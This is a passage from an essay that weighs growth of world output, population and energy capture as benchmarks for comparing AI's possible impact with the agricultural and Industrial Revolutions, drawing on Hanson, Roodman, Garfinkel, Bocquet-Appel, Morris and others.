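All four factors in the table come from one author's account of one event, but the smallest is a little below Cotra's tenfold criterion and the largest is more than fourteen times as large.

The fitted endpoint is the least secure of the estimates. When Hanson refitted his preferred version using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time hardly changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, which counts in that version's favor. But the halfway point moved from 2020 to about 2060, and the refitted curve gave 22-fold growth for the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold. The plain sum came much closer, at 35-fold. Growth this century has also been too slow for the preferred version. At the halfway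 point, the growth rate should be about midway between the farming and industrial rates, or 5% to 6% a year, but the world economy is still growing at about 3%.

Some of the gap comes from an adjustment DeLong made to the data. He thought ordinary statistics missed improvements in the quality and variety of goods, so he added an extra fourfold increase to world output between 1800 and 2000, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year if spread evenly. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and he had no way to measure by how much. Adjusting only the data after 1800 makes the jump at the Industrial Revolution look bigger than it would with consistent data.

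### Growth that speeds up with size

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a very different description of the long run. They proposed that the growth rate of world population depends on how many people there already are. In Roodman's notation, which applies equally to output, their rule is

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

where Y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

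Population size can affect growth because people influence one another. Two isolated villages that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% when counted together. If the villagers can copy each other's inventions, the combined population may grow faster than either village would alone.

Any B above zero makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. For example, if B is 0.55 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, each doubling makes growth 1.46 times as fast, so the second takes 683 years, the third 466 and the fourth 319. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 3,150 years in total. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, to about 1% a year when Roodman wrote in 2020.

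In 1993, Kremer gave the rule an economic basis. He used the same loop between people, ideas and output that Davidson describes, in which income per head stayed near subsistence. He estimated B at 1.22, using population estimates that ran from a million years ago to 1960, just before birth rates fell around the world.

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of the rule to gross world product. He added random shocks whose effects carry forward, so an epidemic in one century can delay later growth. He took population mostly from a 1978 atlas and income from the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, assuming $400 per person per year in 10,000 BCE. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reports a similar pattern. In its analysis, when the world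 economy doubles in size, the amount added each year grows by a factor of about 2.8 to 3.4, which corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75. Under exponential growth, that amount would only double.

Roodman's chart of world output has logarithmic axes for both output and the number of years left until 2050. The data lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". They look gentle partly because the time axis stretches recent centuries and compresses early millennia, which makes a sharp recent bend look more gradual than on an ordinary axis.

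A better test is whether the departures from the curve look random, and Roodman found that they don't. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher than his model predicted from the previous observation, and from 1960 onward it was progressively lower. He concludes that the model "leaves much out". The first run of errors falls in the period when the Industrial Revolution was spreading, which is when we would expect a jump if growth came in steps.

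By 2019, the world economy was growing far more slowly than Roodman's model implies. His median date for infinite output is 2047, 28 years after his last data point. Without the shocks, his equation gives the time left before infinity as 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. For 28 years to remain, the economy would have needed to grow at about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice its actual rate. At 3%, about 60 years would remain.

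Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources. In one simulation where economic activity used up resources, output soared and then collapsed to zero. But he argues that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. In standard growth theory, if output feeds back into every input, including technology, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model.

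Roodman's results also depend on where the series begins. With data from 10,000 BCE onward, the fitted model makes an eventual explosion almost certain. Adding three earlier points, which go back to one million BCE, gives a 98% chance that takeoff would never have happened. Roodman prefers the shorter series partly because the development of language, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, may have changed how growth worked. So even his smooth account allows for one break in how growth worked, long before farming.

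### Garfinkel's criticism and Roodman's reply

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. This is Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel found "very little empirical support" for it. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts that the speedup continued an older trend and thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

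Garfinkel's main complaint is about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted the growth rule to population data up to 1700, the confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with plain exponential growth before the Industrial Revolution. But an exponent of 0.4 would also fit, which would mean a great deal of acceleration. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result because the underlying numbers are unreliable.

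He considers archaeological data more trustworthy. Radiocarbon dates from several regions show bursts of population growth in different millennia. Archaeologists tend to link these bursts to the arrival of intensive farming. Regional bursts at different times fit badly with a single curve for world growth, though he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for distinguishing the two accounts.

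Garfinkel also has a reason, independent of growth estimates, to expect jumps. Nomadic foragers can't build up capital as farmers can. Farm economies got nearly all their energy from plants, moved goods at the speed of wind and animals, and did almost no organized research. He finds it easy to believe that each kind of society had its own maximum growth rate. Modern countries offer a partial parallel, because bad institutions can hold growth down for decades and growth can surge once they are removed.

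The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with much of this in a long exchange below the post. He argued that three exponentials joined together will fit almost any history that accelerates with some noise, so a good fit shows little. He also argued that growth must have sped up at some point between the two revolutions. If population grew fivefold from 1 CE to 1700 and had grown at the same rate for the 10,000 years before, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in that earlier period, which nobody thinks happened. Christiano acknowledged that this argument is sensitive to the population estimate for 1 CE. If population only doubled from 1 CE to 1500, the same reasoning gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is far more believable. An error of that size in the estimate is quite possible.

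They also disagreed about Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial societies. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely, because many separate changes would normally happen at different times and add up to a gradual shift. Garfinkel answered that the changes did happen within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can fully explain why. He ended up regarding the two accounts as about equally plausible.

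Roodman also replied to the post, objecting that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above zero. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is far from Kremer's but still implies accelerating growth and a curve that goes to infinity. The correction is fair, but the early data are too poor to distinguish 0.55 from a much smaller exponent.

He also asked for clearer standards of fit. One can draw any curve through a set of points and call the differences noise, so a model can be tested only if it specifies what the noise should look like. Roodman had specified this for his own model, which is how he discovered its runs of errors. Hanson's papers report the average size of the errors without such a test.

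Roodman conceded that it was quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He liked the regional farming data best in Garfinkel's work. When he fitted his own model only to data up to 1700, it gave a probability of about 10% to output as high as the actual level in 1820. This result is surprising enough to suggest an episode, but far from proof. He still objected that nobody had written down a simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes, whereas the hyperbolic rule follows from ordinary growth theory.

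### What each account implies for the benchmark

If Hanson is right, history does contain jumps in growth for AI to match, and they are far larger than tenfold. Speeding up today's growth by a factor of 61 would cut the world economy's doubling time from 23 years to between four and five months. Hanson's forecasts go further because he starts from the fitted industrial mode and assumes that the next change will be about as large as earlier ones. The May 2000 version of his paper puts the next doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. His forecasts changed a great deal as he revised the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, put the next doubling time between one month and four years, while the abstract of the final version of his paper gives it in days. With only two or three past transitions to average, a small change in method can shift the result by a factor of ten or more.

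If growth comes in steps, it is also possible to notice a transition early. In Hanson's model, the new mode exists as a small, fast-growing part of the economy long before total growth changes. In Christiano's AI example, an automated sector that doubles every one or two years adds about five percentage points to growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later. Someone looking for a new mode would therefore watch that sector's growth instead of waiting for growth in gross world product to change.

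If growth is hyperbolic, the tenfold criterion does not identify any special period in history. With B at 0.55, growth becomes ten times as fast whenever the economy becomes about 66 times as large, whether or not there is a revolution. Starting from 3% a year, the equation alone would bring growth to 30% in about 55 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that Roodman's full model gets there sooner, with even odds of 30% growth by 2043. Its author, Davidson, has reservations about the model, and the growth theories he finds most plausible can explain why growth has not accelerated since 1880.

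Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of any future explosion in output. On his account, AI could raise growth to 30% a year and still only return the world economy to its old path. Such growth would still transform the world, and 30% would still work as a threshold. But we could no longer derive that threshold from the size of the Industrial Revolution, because it would have no definite size.

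If Garfinkel is right, only the Industrial Revolution is usable as a benchmark for growth. Growth clearly rose around that time, but the rates before and after farming began are close to guesswork, so "comparable to the agricultural revolution" has no reliable meaning in terms of growth. Even the industrial rise took centuries, and the data for its early part are weak. Garfinkel is confident that the world grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but not about the shape of the curve. Some of that growth may have come from a lucky event, the spread of crops such as potatoes and maize beyond the Americas. AI has to match the effect of those crops too if the jump is dated from before they spread, but dating it from 1750 makes them part of the baseline and the jump about sevenfold.

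## Population as the benchmark

Population is the natural measure of progress in a Malthusian economy, where extra output ends up supporting more people. Collins notes in *Agriculture and population growth* that population generally grew in line with technology until the eighteenth century. For the same reason, Hanson could use population as a stand-in for early output.

A large change in population can mean three things:

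- a larger number of people;
- a faster yearly growth rate;
- a higher density, in the sense that the same land can support more people.

Worldwide, population and density rise together because the amount of land hardly changes. Within a region, population can grow without settled areas becoming denser. The first people to enter the Americas could grow in number by spreading into empty land, even though each valley fed no more foragers than before. Farming raised the number of people a valley could feed. A large population doesn't imply a high growth rate, because a population can become very large by growing slowly for a very long time.

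### Estimates for the whole world

In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) compared six sets of population estimates and preferred the HYDE 3.2 database. He summarized typical values for each period, counting everyone who lived between 10,000 BCE and 1750 as a farmer.

| Period | Typical growth per year | Typical density (people per km²) | Range of density |
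|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, before 10,000 BCE | 0% | 0.1 | 0.0–3.5 |
| Farming, 10,000 BCE to 1750 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.03–6.0 |
| Industry, since 1750 | 1% | 20 | 6–56 |

The ranges are more useful here than the typical values because the lowest and highest densities appear to match the beginning and end of each period. World population rose about 200-fold while most people were farmers or becoming farmers, and has risen about ninefold since. The agricultural revolution produced a much larger proportional increase, although it added only about 6 people per square kilometer, compared with 50 so far in the industrial era. The beginning of farming accounts for only part of the 200-fold rise, which also includes the effects of irrigation, iron tools and everything else that farmers invented in nearly 12,000 years.

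The typical growth rate for farmers, 0.1% a year, is misleading. A population that grew at that rate from 10,000 BCE to 1750 would have become more than 100,000 times as large. A 200-fold rise over that time requires average growth of only about 0.045% a year, so the 0.1% rate can apply to only some of the farming centuries.

Newberry is cautious about all of these numbers. He calls the usual method "educated guess-work", and most datasets borrow from older ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. In a 1978 atlas that is one of the main sources, McEvedy and Jones estimated world population before 10,000 BCE partly from how densely gorillas live today. Newberry also reports, with reservations, an estimate that 8 to 9 billion people lived between 190,000 and 10,000 BCE. If that is right, about as many people are alive now as lived in those 180,000 years before farming.

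### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Archaeologists can measure population growth without guessing how many people there were. People leave charcoal, bones and other remains that archaeologists can date with radiocarbon, and larger populations leave more of them. The number of dated remains from each period is therefore a rough record of how population rose and fell.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used radiocarbon dates to test whether farming made populations grow faster. They gathered 7,986 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging throughout the period studied, and discarded 86 with measurement errors above 300 years. Each of the remaining 7,900 dates is a spread of possible calendar years. They added these spreads together to get a curve that is high in centuries when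 many of the remains probably originated, then corrected it for the greater loss of older material. The curve's height can't give the number of people, but its slope on a logarithmic axis gives the population's growth rate.

Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the number of these foragers grew by an average of 0.041% (±0.003) a year, or 0.053% without the correction for lost material. Earlier radiocarbon studies had found similar rates in Australia, in North America as a whole, and in Europe, where people were already farming or were taking it up. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had no direct link to faster long-term growth. Robert Bettinger's commentary on the study, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016), makes the same comparison.

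A population growing at 0.04% a year doubles in about 1,700 years and grows about 55-fold in 10,000 years. A population can therefore become vastly larger without a jump in its growth rate. However, a foraging population that kept growing at that rate would eventually have run short of wild food.

Zahid and colleagues also calculated how closely births and deaths must balance to produce such slow growth. With survival rates like those of modern foragers, a population grows by 0.04% a year if women have 4.11 children on average, and by 0.08% if they have 4.15. Growth of 0.04% a year is only about 1% per 25-year generation, so having 1% more children raises it to about 2% and doubles the growth rate. A 1% improvement in women's chances of surviving to the middle of their childbearing years has nearly the same effect.

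From this, Zahid and colleagues infer that something kept births and deaths close together for thousands of years. They suggest the global climate or human biology as the cause, because the rates matched across such different environments, but they don't identify a mechanism.

The comparison sets foragers on one continent against farmers on another, whereas the ideal test would follow the same region before and after farming. People had only recently settled the Americas, so the forager population there may have had unusual room to grow. Zahid and colleagues also cite published estimates of world population, which give a growth rate of 0.043% a year, as an independent check on the radiocarbon method. Those estimates come from an earlier version of HYDE and are the kind of guesswork that Newberry warns about, so the check is much weaker than it seems.

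### More births and more deaths

Cemeteries provide separate evidence about fertility. Where women have more children, young people make up more of the population and therefore more of the dead. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel measures this by the share of people who died before age 20 among all who died at 5 or older. He leaves out younger children because their skeletons are often missing. *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition* (Bocquet-Appel, 2008) reports on nearly 20,000 skeletons from 138 cemeteries, where the share was 22.3% among nomadic hunter-gatherers and 25.4% among farmers.

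He also arranged 133 cemeteries in the northern hemisphere by their date relative to the local start of farming. He estimated that average births per woman rose from 5.2 to 6.8 over about a thousand years. A table in the same chapter gives the later figure as 7.2, which fits the rise of two births he reports in *When the world's population took off* (2011). *The first baby boom* (2006), a news report on his research, describes a 20 to 30% increase in the proportion of immature skeletons over 500 to 700 years, and evidence of a similar change in 60 American cemeteries.

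Bocquet-Appel attributes the extra births to an increase in the energy available to mothers. Women in villages no longer had to carry small children over long distances, and grain and lentils gave them more calories than game or fish. Both changes shortened the time before a mother could conceive again.

Deaths must have risen as well. If births per woman had gone from 5.2 to 6.8 with no change in mortality, each generation would have been about 30% larger than the last, and the population would have grown more than 40,000-fold within a thousand years. Bocquet-Appel therefore infers that dirty drinking water, diseases from livestock and shorter breastfeeding pushed up the death rate almost as fast as the birth rate, though he could not detect this rise in the skeletons themselves. He puts the resulting growth at only 0.1 to 0.2% a year. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions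 at the Origins of Agriculture*, describe a similar pattern, with shorter gaps between births more than making up for any extra deaths, so the population grew even as health got worse.

Even 0.1% a year is more than twice the rate that Zahid and colleagues found. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) provide figures that can resolve most of the conflict. They combined skeletons from 101 cemeteries with 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions of central and northwestern Europe. Farming reached these regions at different times, so they counted years from its local arrival. To allow for larger farming settlements, they assumed that each farming site represented two to eight times as many people as a foraging site. The share of young skeletons and the radiocarbon curve rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.88.

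After farming arrived, population grew by 0.172% a year for 420 years and then shrank by 0.024% a year for about 840 years. The average loss was about a fifth. Downey and colleagues compare the loss in some regions, such as Britain, to the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60% of the population.

The population roughly doubled during the growth phase. After the decline, it was still nearly 1.7 times as large as it had been 1,260 years earlier, at the start of the growth phase. That is average growth of about 0.04% a year. Zahid and colleagues found the same rate among the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado. So early farming could cause a boom but barely change the long-term growth rate. Zahid and colleagues allow for this when they write that the effects of agriculture could appear as short-term fluctuations. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, though, because their European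 data overlap.

The European record also provides part of the before-and-after test missing from the American comparison. The trend that Downey and colleagues fitted to foragers before farming arrived corresponds to population growth of only about 0.01% a year. On that evidence, farming sped up growth in Europe, at least for a few centuries. Genetic studies give mixed results. Newberry cites one in which growth increased fivefold with farming, while Zahid and colleagues cite others in which the main expansion came before farming.

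### What long averages hide

A boom of 0.172% a year is slow compared with the growth of foragers whom anthropologists have counted directly. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, list five such peoples. The Dobe !Kung of southern Africa grew by 0.26% a year, and the other four by 1.4 to 2%. Tax records of the Sámi, who were still mostly hunter-gatherers in northern Scandinavia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, show growth of 1 to 3% a year in good periods, but also crashes, some after wars and some when game ran short. Even at 1% a year, 100 foragers would have billions of descendants in under 2,000 years, so setbacks must have canceled most of the growth.

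Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such swings. They took a simulated forager population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and built the usual curve. The curve followed the population's average size but missed nearly all the booms and crashes. A long-term growth rate of 0.04% could therefore reflect either steady growth or repeated booms and crashes.

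Tallavaara and Jørgensen also warn against deriving births per woman from these long averages, as Zahid and colleagues did. This is a reason to doubt the estimate that prehistoric women had 4.11 children each, though small changes in births would still have a large effect on slow growth. But if hunger and war repeatedly cut populations back, births and deaths didn't need to stay finely balanced from one generation to the next.

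The population growth rate is a poor measure of the agricultural revolution. Farming populations probably grew faster than foraging ones for some centuries in some places, but foragers may have had many spurts of faster growth that were too short to leave a trace.

Density is a better measure than growth rate, because farmers could raise the limit on their numbers by working to make the land more productive. In Tallavaara and Jørgensen's account, a foraging population can't keep growing unless its environment becomes more productive. Warming after the last ice age may have let foragers in America increase for thousands of years. The equal growth rates of foragers in Wyoming and farmers in Europe may therefore have had different causes, and only the farmers' improvements to the land could have sustained growth up to the densities of 1750.

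### From 600 million people to 8 billion

There is no comparable doubt about the jump in population growth in the industrial era. The figures below are rounded.

| Year | World population | Average growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.6 billion | – |
| 1800 | 1.0 billion | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.5% |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 0.9% |
| 2000 | 6.1 billion | 1.8% |
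| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 1.2% |

Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, about fifty times the long-term rate of 0.04%, and has since fallen below 1%. The Industrial Revolution can't explain the whole rise, because population was already growing by 0.5% a year in the eighteenth century, when Britain had barely begun to industrialize and most of the world had not begun.

Early industrial progress still went largely into population growth. In *Escaping from the Shadow of Malthus*, DeLong (2024) estimates that technology grew 6% per century before 1500 and a third of a percent per year from 1770 to 1870. The second rate is more than five times the first, but he considers it far too slow to have broken the Malthusian pattern. Living standards improved somewhat because population took time to catch up.

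In the demographic transition that followed, death rates fell before birth rates did, and population grew quickly in the interval. By Bocquet-Appel's figures, life expectancy at birth has risen from 25 to 70 years over three centuries, and the average number of children per woman has fallen from 8 to 2 or fewer. During this period, world population grew sixfold in 150 years. The transition took nearly 250 years in the United Kingdom and 150 in Denmark.

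Bocquet-Appel regards this as a mirror image of what happened when people took up farming. Among early farmers, the birth rate rose before the death rate did, while in industrial societies the death rate fell before the birth rate did. In both cases, population grew fast only until the second rate caught up. The growth rate of the 1960s was a temporary effect of industrialization, but the larger population has lasted.

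Quartz's *Much of the modern world is explained by one population spike* attributes the fall in birth rates to rising education and wealth. It puts fertility in the developed world below 1.72 births per woman, compared with the roughly 2.1 a population needs to replace itself without immigration. Annual births worldwide hardly rose between 1980 and 2012 and have fallen since.

Population stopped tracking economic power once richer people began to have fewer children. The economist Oded Galor estimates that world income per head rose fourteenfold over the past two centuries. Population rose about eightfold, so total output grew more than a hundredfold, or nearly seven doublings. Only three of those doublings came from population growth. Today the world economy grows by about 3% a year and population by less than 1%, so a head count leaves out more than two-thirds of the growth. In a country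 with a constant population, it would show no growth even if income per head doubled every 35 years.

### What the measure could mean for AI

If population growth is taken literally as the benchmark, AI will almost certainly fall short. A tenfold rise in today's growth rate would mean 8 or 9% a year, but even the fastest-growing forager populations in Tallavaara and Jørgensen's records grew by only about 3%. Even if AI led to treatments that prevented every death, the world's population would grow at its birth rate, roughly 1.6% a year, which is still below the peak growth rate of the 1960s.

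The number of people is no easier to match. A ninefold rise like the one since 1750 would bring the world to about 75 billion. At 3% growth a year, that would take more than seventy years, and nothing suggests that people want families large enough to sustain such growth. AI might greatly increase the number of people the land could feed, as farming did, but even a tenfold increase could leave population density unchanged, because extra food no longer leads parents to have more children.

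Population would clearly reflect a transition in which AI killed a large share of humanity, and Karnofsky's wording doesn't require the transition to be good. But population is a poor benchmark for AI's impact because it would miss nearly every effect other than disasters.

In the growth loop that Davidson describes, AI could take the place of a growing population through the work it performs, so nobody has to decide how many AI workers there are. That number would be hard to define, since copies of one program can run at different speeds and handle many tasks at once. If AI did restart the loop, growth in gross world product would accelerate, but a census might not show the change at all.

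## Energy capture as the benchmark

Energy capture is a society's total intake of food, fuel and raw materials, measured in kilocalories per person per day. It could measure both revolutions better than income or population does. Income per head barely reflects the agricultural revolution, and population no longer tracks economic power. Energy capture rose in both revolutions, and the best-known estimates put the increase at roughly the same factor, a little over six.

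Those estimates come from Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) counts all the energy people use as food, fuel and raw materials. Food includes what they feed to working animals and to animals they later eat. It takes about ten calories of feed to produce one calorie of meat, so a diet rich in meat can represent 10,000 kcal a day, although hardly anyone can eat more than 3,000 for long and stay healthy. Fuel includes wind and water power as well as wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power. Raw materials are those used in buildings, tools, pots and clothes.

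### Why Morris starts with energy

Adults who get much less than 2,000 kcal a day weaken and eventually die, and people need more energy than that to house themselves, raise children or fight their neighbors. Morris also measures organization, war-making and information technology, and one could regard all three as ways of using energy. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) extends the argument, writing that "it all comes down to energy" however people define prosperity.

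Morris separates food from everything else because a person can eat only so much. In a Malthusian economy, extra food led to a larger population, but gains in fuel and materials could build up over the centuries as warmer houses, better pots and metal tools. He therefore rejects the economic historian Gregory Clark's claim that living standards around 1800 were, on average, no higher than those of Stone Age foragers some hundred thousand years earlier. He thinks people who make such claims look only at food.

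Energy capture can serve as a benchmark only if a society with twice as much energy can do about twice as much. The argument shows only that every society needs energy. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil (2004) considers it natural to read history as a climb to higher energy flows, but he also calls such readings deterministic.

### How he built the series

Morris began with a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in *Scientific American* in 1971. Cook put energy use per person at about 2,000 kcal a day for the earliest humans, 12,000 for early farmers, 26,000 for northwest Europeans around 1400, 77,000 for western Europeans around 1860 and 230,000 for North Americans around 1970. He gave no sources. Morris used the figures to set a rough level for each way of life, then looked for evidence that particular societies had been above or below it.

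He worked from the best-documented periods to the worst. For recent centuries, he combined fuel statistics with estimates of the wood and other plant material that households burned or built with, which official figures mostly omit. His total of 38,000 kcal for 1800 consists of 7,000 from fossil fuels, 6,000 from food and animal feed, and 25,000 from other plant material. For Greece and Rome, he used wage records. If a day's pay bought ten liters of wheat, for example, it was worth about 25,700 kcal. For late Ice Age foragers, he relied on studies of modern foragers. For the long period between those foragers and Greece, he mainly compared ruins. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, for example, archaeologists found a small mudbrick house from about 8000 BCE directly above the postholes of flimsy huts from about 12,000 BCE.

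Morris made one series for the West and one for the East. Each follows whichever region was most developed at the time, so neither describes the world as a whole. In the West, that region was first the hills of southwest Asia, then Egypt and Mesopotamia, the Mediterranean, northwest Europe and finally the United States.

### Two sixfold rises

The table below uses Morris's Western figures. The growth rates are averages calculated from them.

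| Period | Energy per person per day | Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 5,000 to 8,000 kcal | 1.6 | 0.009% |
| 5000 BCE–100 CE | 8,000 to 31,000 kcal | 3.9 | 0.027% |
| 100–1700 | 31,000 to 32,000 kcal | 1.03 | 0.002% |
| 1700–1800 | 32,000 to 38,000 kcal | 1.2 | 0.17% |
| 1800–2000 | 38,000 to 230,000 kcal | 6.1 | 0.9% |

From 10,000 BCE to 1700, energy per person rose 6.4-fold, slightly more than it did from 1800 to 2000. But the first rise took 11,700 years and the second took 200. The doubling time was about 4,400 years in the farming era and 77 years in the industrial one, so growth became over fifty times faster. The industrial rise was also about seven times larger in absolute terms, at 192,000 kcal against 27,000. (Morris's text describes the increase from 1800 to 1900 as 242 percent. His figures of 38,000 and 92,000 make it 142%, since the later figure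 is 242% of the earlier one.)

The two factors match only if the agricultural revolution includes the whole farming era up to 1700. If it means the beginning of farming, as Karnofsky's term does, a better comparison is the first 5,000 years, when energy per person rose by a factor of only 1.6. Some of that increase came from building better houses and making pottery, not from crops.

Later inventions account for much of the rise in energy capture after that. Morris dates the first cattle-drawn plows to about 6300 BCE and says they doubled or tripled the land a family could farm. Specialized oxen, wheeled carts and sailing ships followed over the next few thousand years. In his account, the full set of methods for growing grain on unirrigated land was not complete in southwest Asia until about 4000 BCE, when energy capture was 10,000 kcal, twice its level in 10,000 BCE. Cities, metalworking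 and long-distance trade contributed much of the remaining threefold rise. These all depended on farming, but steam engines did too, so depending on farming is not enough to make a later development part of the agricultural revolution.

By the first century CE, energy capture in the Roman core had almost reached the level of northwest Europe in 1700. It fell after Rome's peak and took some 1,500 years to recover. Morris thinks a society that gets its energy from plants, animals, wind and water can't capture much more than 30,000 kcal per person per day. British engineers removed that limit in the eighteenth century, when they learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion.

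The industrial factor also depends on the region. The Western figure for 1800 describes Britain and the one for 2000 describes the United States, so part of the rise is a difference between two countries. In the Eastern series, energy capture grew from 36,000 kcal in China's Yangzi delta in 1800 to 104,000 in Japan in 2000, a factor of only 2.9 even though Japan had industrialized by then. Using the rise in energy capture as a benchmark for AI therefore requires choosing between a factor of about six and a factor of about three.

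The comparison changes again if we count total energy instead of energy per person, because per-person figures leave out population growth, the main change that farming brought. World population grew about 200-fold in the farming era and about sixfold from 1800 to 2000. If everyone had used as much energy as people in the leading region, total use would have grown almost 1,300-fold in the farming era and 37-fold from 1800 to 2000. Both figures are too high because most of the world used less energy than the leading region, but total energy use clearly grew by a larger factor in the farming era.

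### What farming added per hour of work

Energy per person can stay nearly flat even when each worker gets much more food per hour of labor. In *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) measured hourly returns among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who forage and grow crops in Bolivia. They recorded how long people spent getting and preparing food, how much they brought home and, using portable equipment that measured their breathing, how much energy the work took. The Tsimane acquired roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much food energy per hour as the Hadza.

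A compilation of published figures covers 14 foraging societies and 22 that practice horticulture, or small-scale crop growing. The horticulturalists gained 2,162 kcal an hour on average, three times the foragers' 729. They worked about as long, 4.1 hours a day compared with the foragers' 4.5. The difference in hourly returns falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.052), and the two groups overlap a great deal, so some foragers do as well as horticulturalists or better.

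These results complicate Lenton and Scheffer's observation that early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort than foraging. But the present-day horticulturalists in the sample grow crops that have been improved over thousands of years, so they may get much higher returns than the first farmers did. Kraft and colleagues also count only food energy, whereas most of the increase in Morris's series comes from fuel and materials.

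If the first farmers did get three times as much food per hour of work, Morris's figures suggest that they used most of the gain to feed additional children, since energy per person rose by only 60% in 5,000 years. Measured by food per hour of work, the agricultural revolution would therefore look larger and faster than it does when measured by energy capture. For AI, the closest equivalent would be output per hour of human work, which is closely related to economic growth.

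### How far to trust the estimates

*Why America Won't Be Great Again* (2020), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, uses the series to chart the rise and fall of Western power but describes it as closer to a "back-of-the-envelope guess" than a measurement. Morris reports that the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow called attempts to measure ancient incomes or inequality, his in particular, "a bit silly".

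Peter Turchin, who studies long-run history with mathematical models, accepts this kind of estimate but wants each component calculated. In *Which Preindustrial Society was the Most Energy-Rich?* (2020), he recalls challenging Morris on that question and asks readers to support their answers with numbers. He starts with foragers. A moderately active adult uses about 115 watts, and a cooking fire that burns half a kilogram of dry wood a day adds roughly 100. The total of about 200 watts is 4,100 kcal a day, close to Morris's 4,000 for the late Ice Age.

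His next example is less helpful to Morris. A peasant's steel axe head weighs about a kilogram, takes some 50 megajoules to make and lasts five years. That averages 0.3 watts, or about 6 kcal a day. A hundred such objects would add only 600 kcal a day to the Roman total, which Morris puts at 31,000. Most of the total must come from fuel, feed and building materials, so the huge quantities of ironware and pottery on Roman sites are weaker evidence of high energy use than they seem.

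The estimates differ most for Rome. Wages in Rome and Pompeii were worth from 12,000 to 43,000 kcal a day, with an average of about 25,000. Estimates of Roman output per head, converted to energy, range from about 4,400 kcal for the whole empire to 12,700 for Italy. Morris argues that these estimates leave out most of the fuel and building materials. In a 2010 book, Smil put American energy use at thirty to fifty times the Roman level, which implies that Romans used 4,600 to 7,700 kcal. Morris replies that this would place Rome among the simplest farming societies on record, and that according to Smil's own earlier data, northwest Europeans in the eighteenth century got at least 21,700 kcal from plant fuels alone.

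Morris has the stronger argument, but the estimates differ by a factor of four or more, which shows how weak the evidence is. If Smil is right, nearly all of the rise in the farming era came after Rome. The total increase would still be 6.4-fold, since it depends only on the first and last figures.

The last figure, 32,000 kcal for 1700, is also uncertain. Morris calls it "necessarily a guess", though he thinks it is probably within 10% of the truth. He reached it partly by assuming that Cook was right about 1400 and adding a plausible amount of growth. Morris later wrote that his numbers consistently came out near Cook's, but this agreement is weak support for either set of estimates because Morris had started from Cook's figures.

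*Power to the People* (Kander, Malanima and Warde, 2013) estimates that Europe's total energy use grew little between 1500 and 1800, and that energy per person fell slightly in the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. In Morris's series, energy per person rose from 27,000 to 38,000 kcal over the same three centuries. The two may differ largely because the book covers all of Europe and Morris covers only its most advanced parts. The book also describes its trend before 1800 as a rough estimate. But if it is right about Europe as a whole, the Industrial Revolution was a sharper break for the average European than Morris's series suggests.

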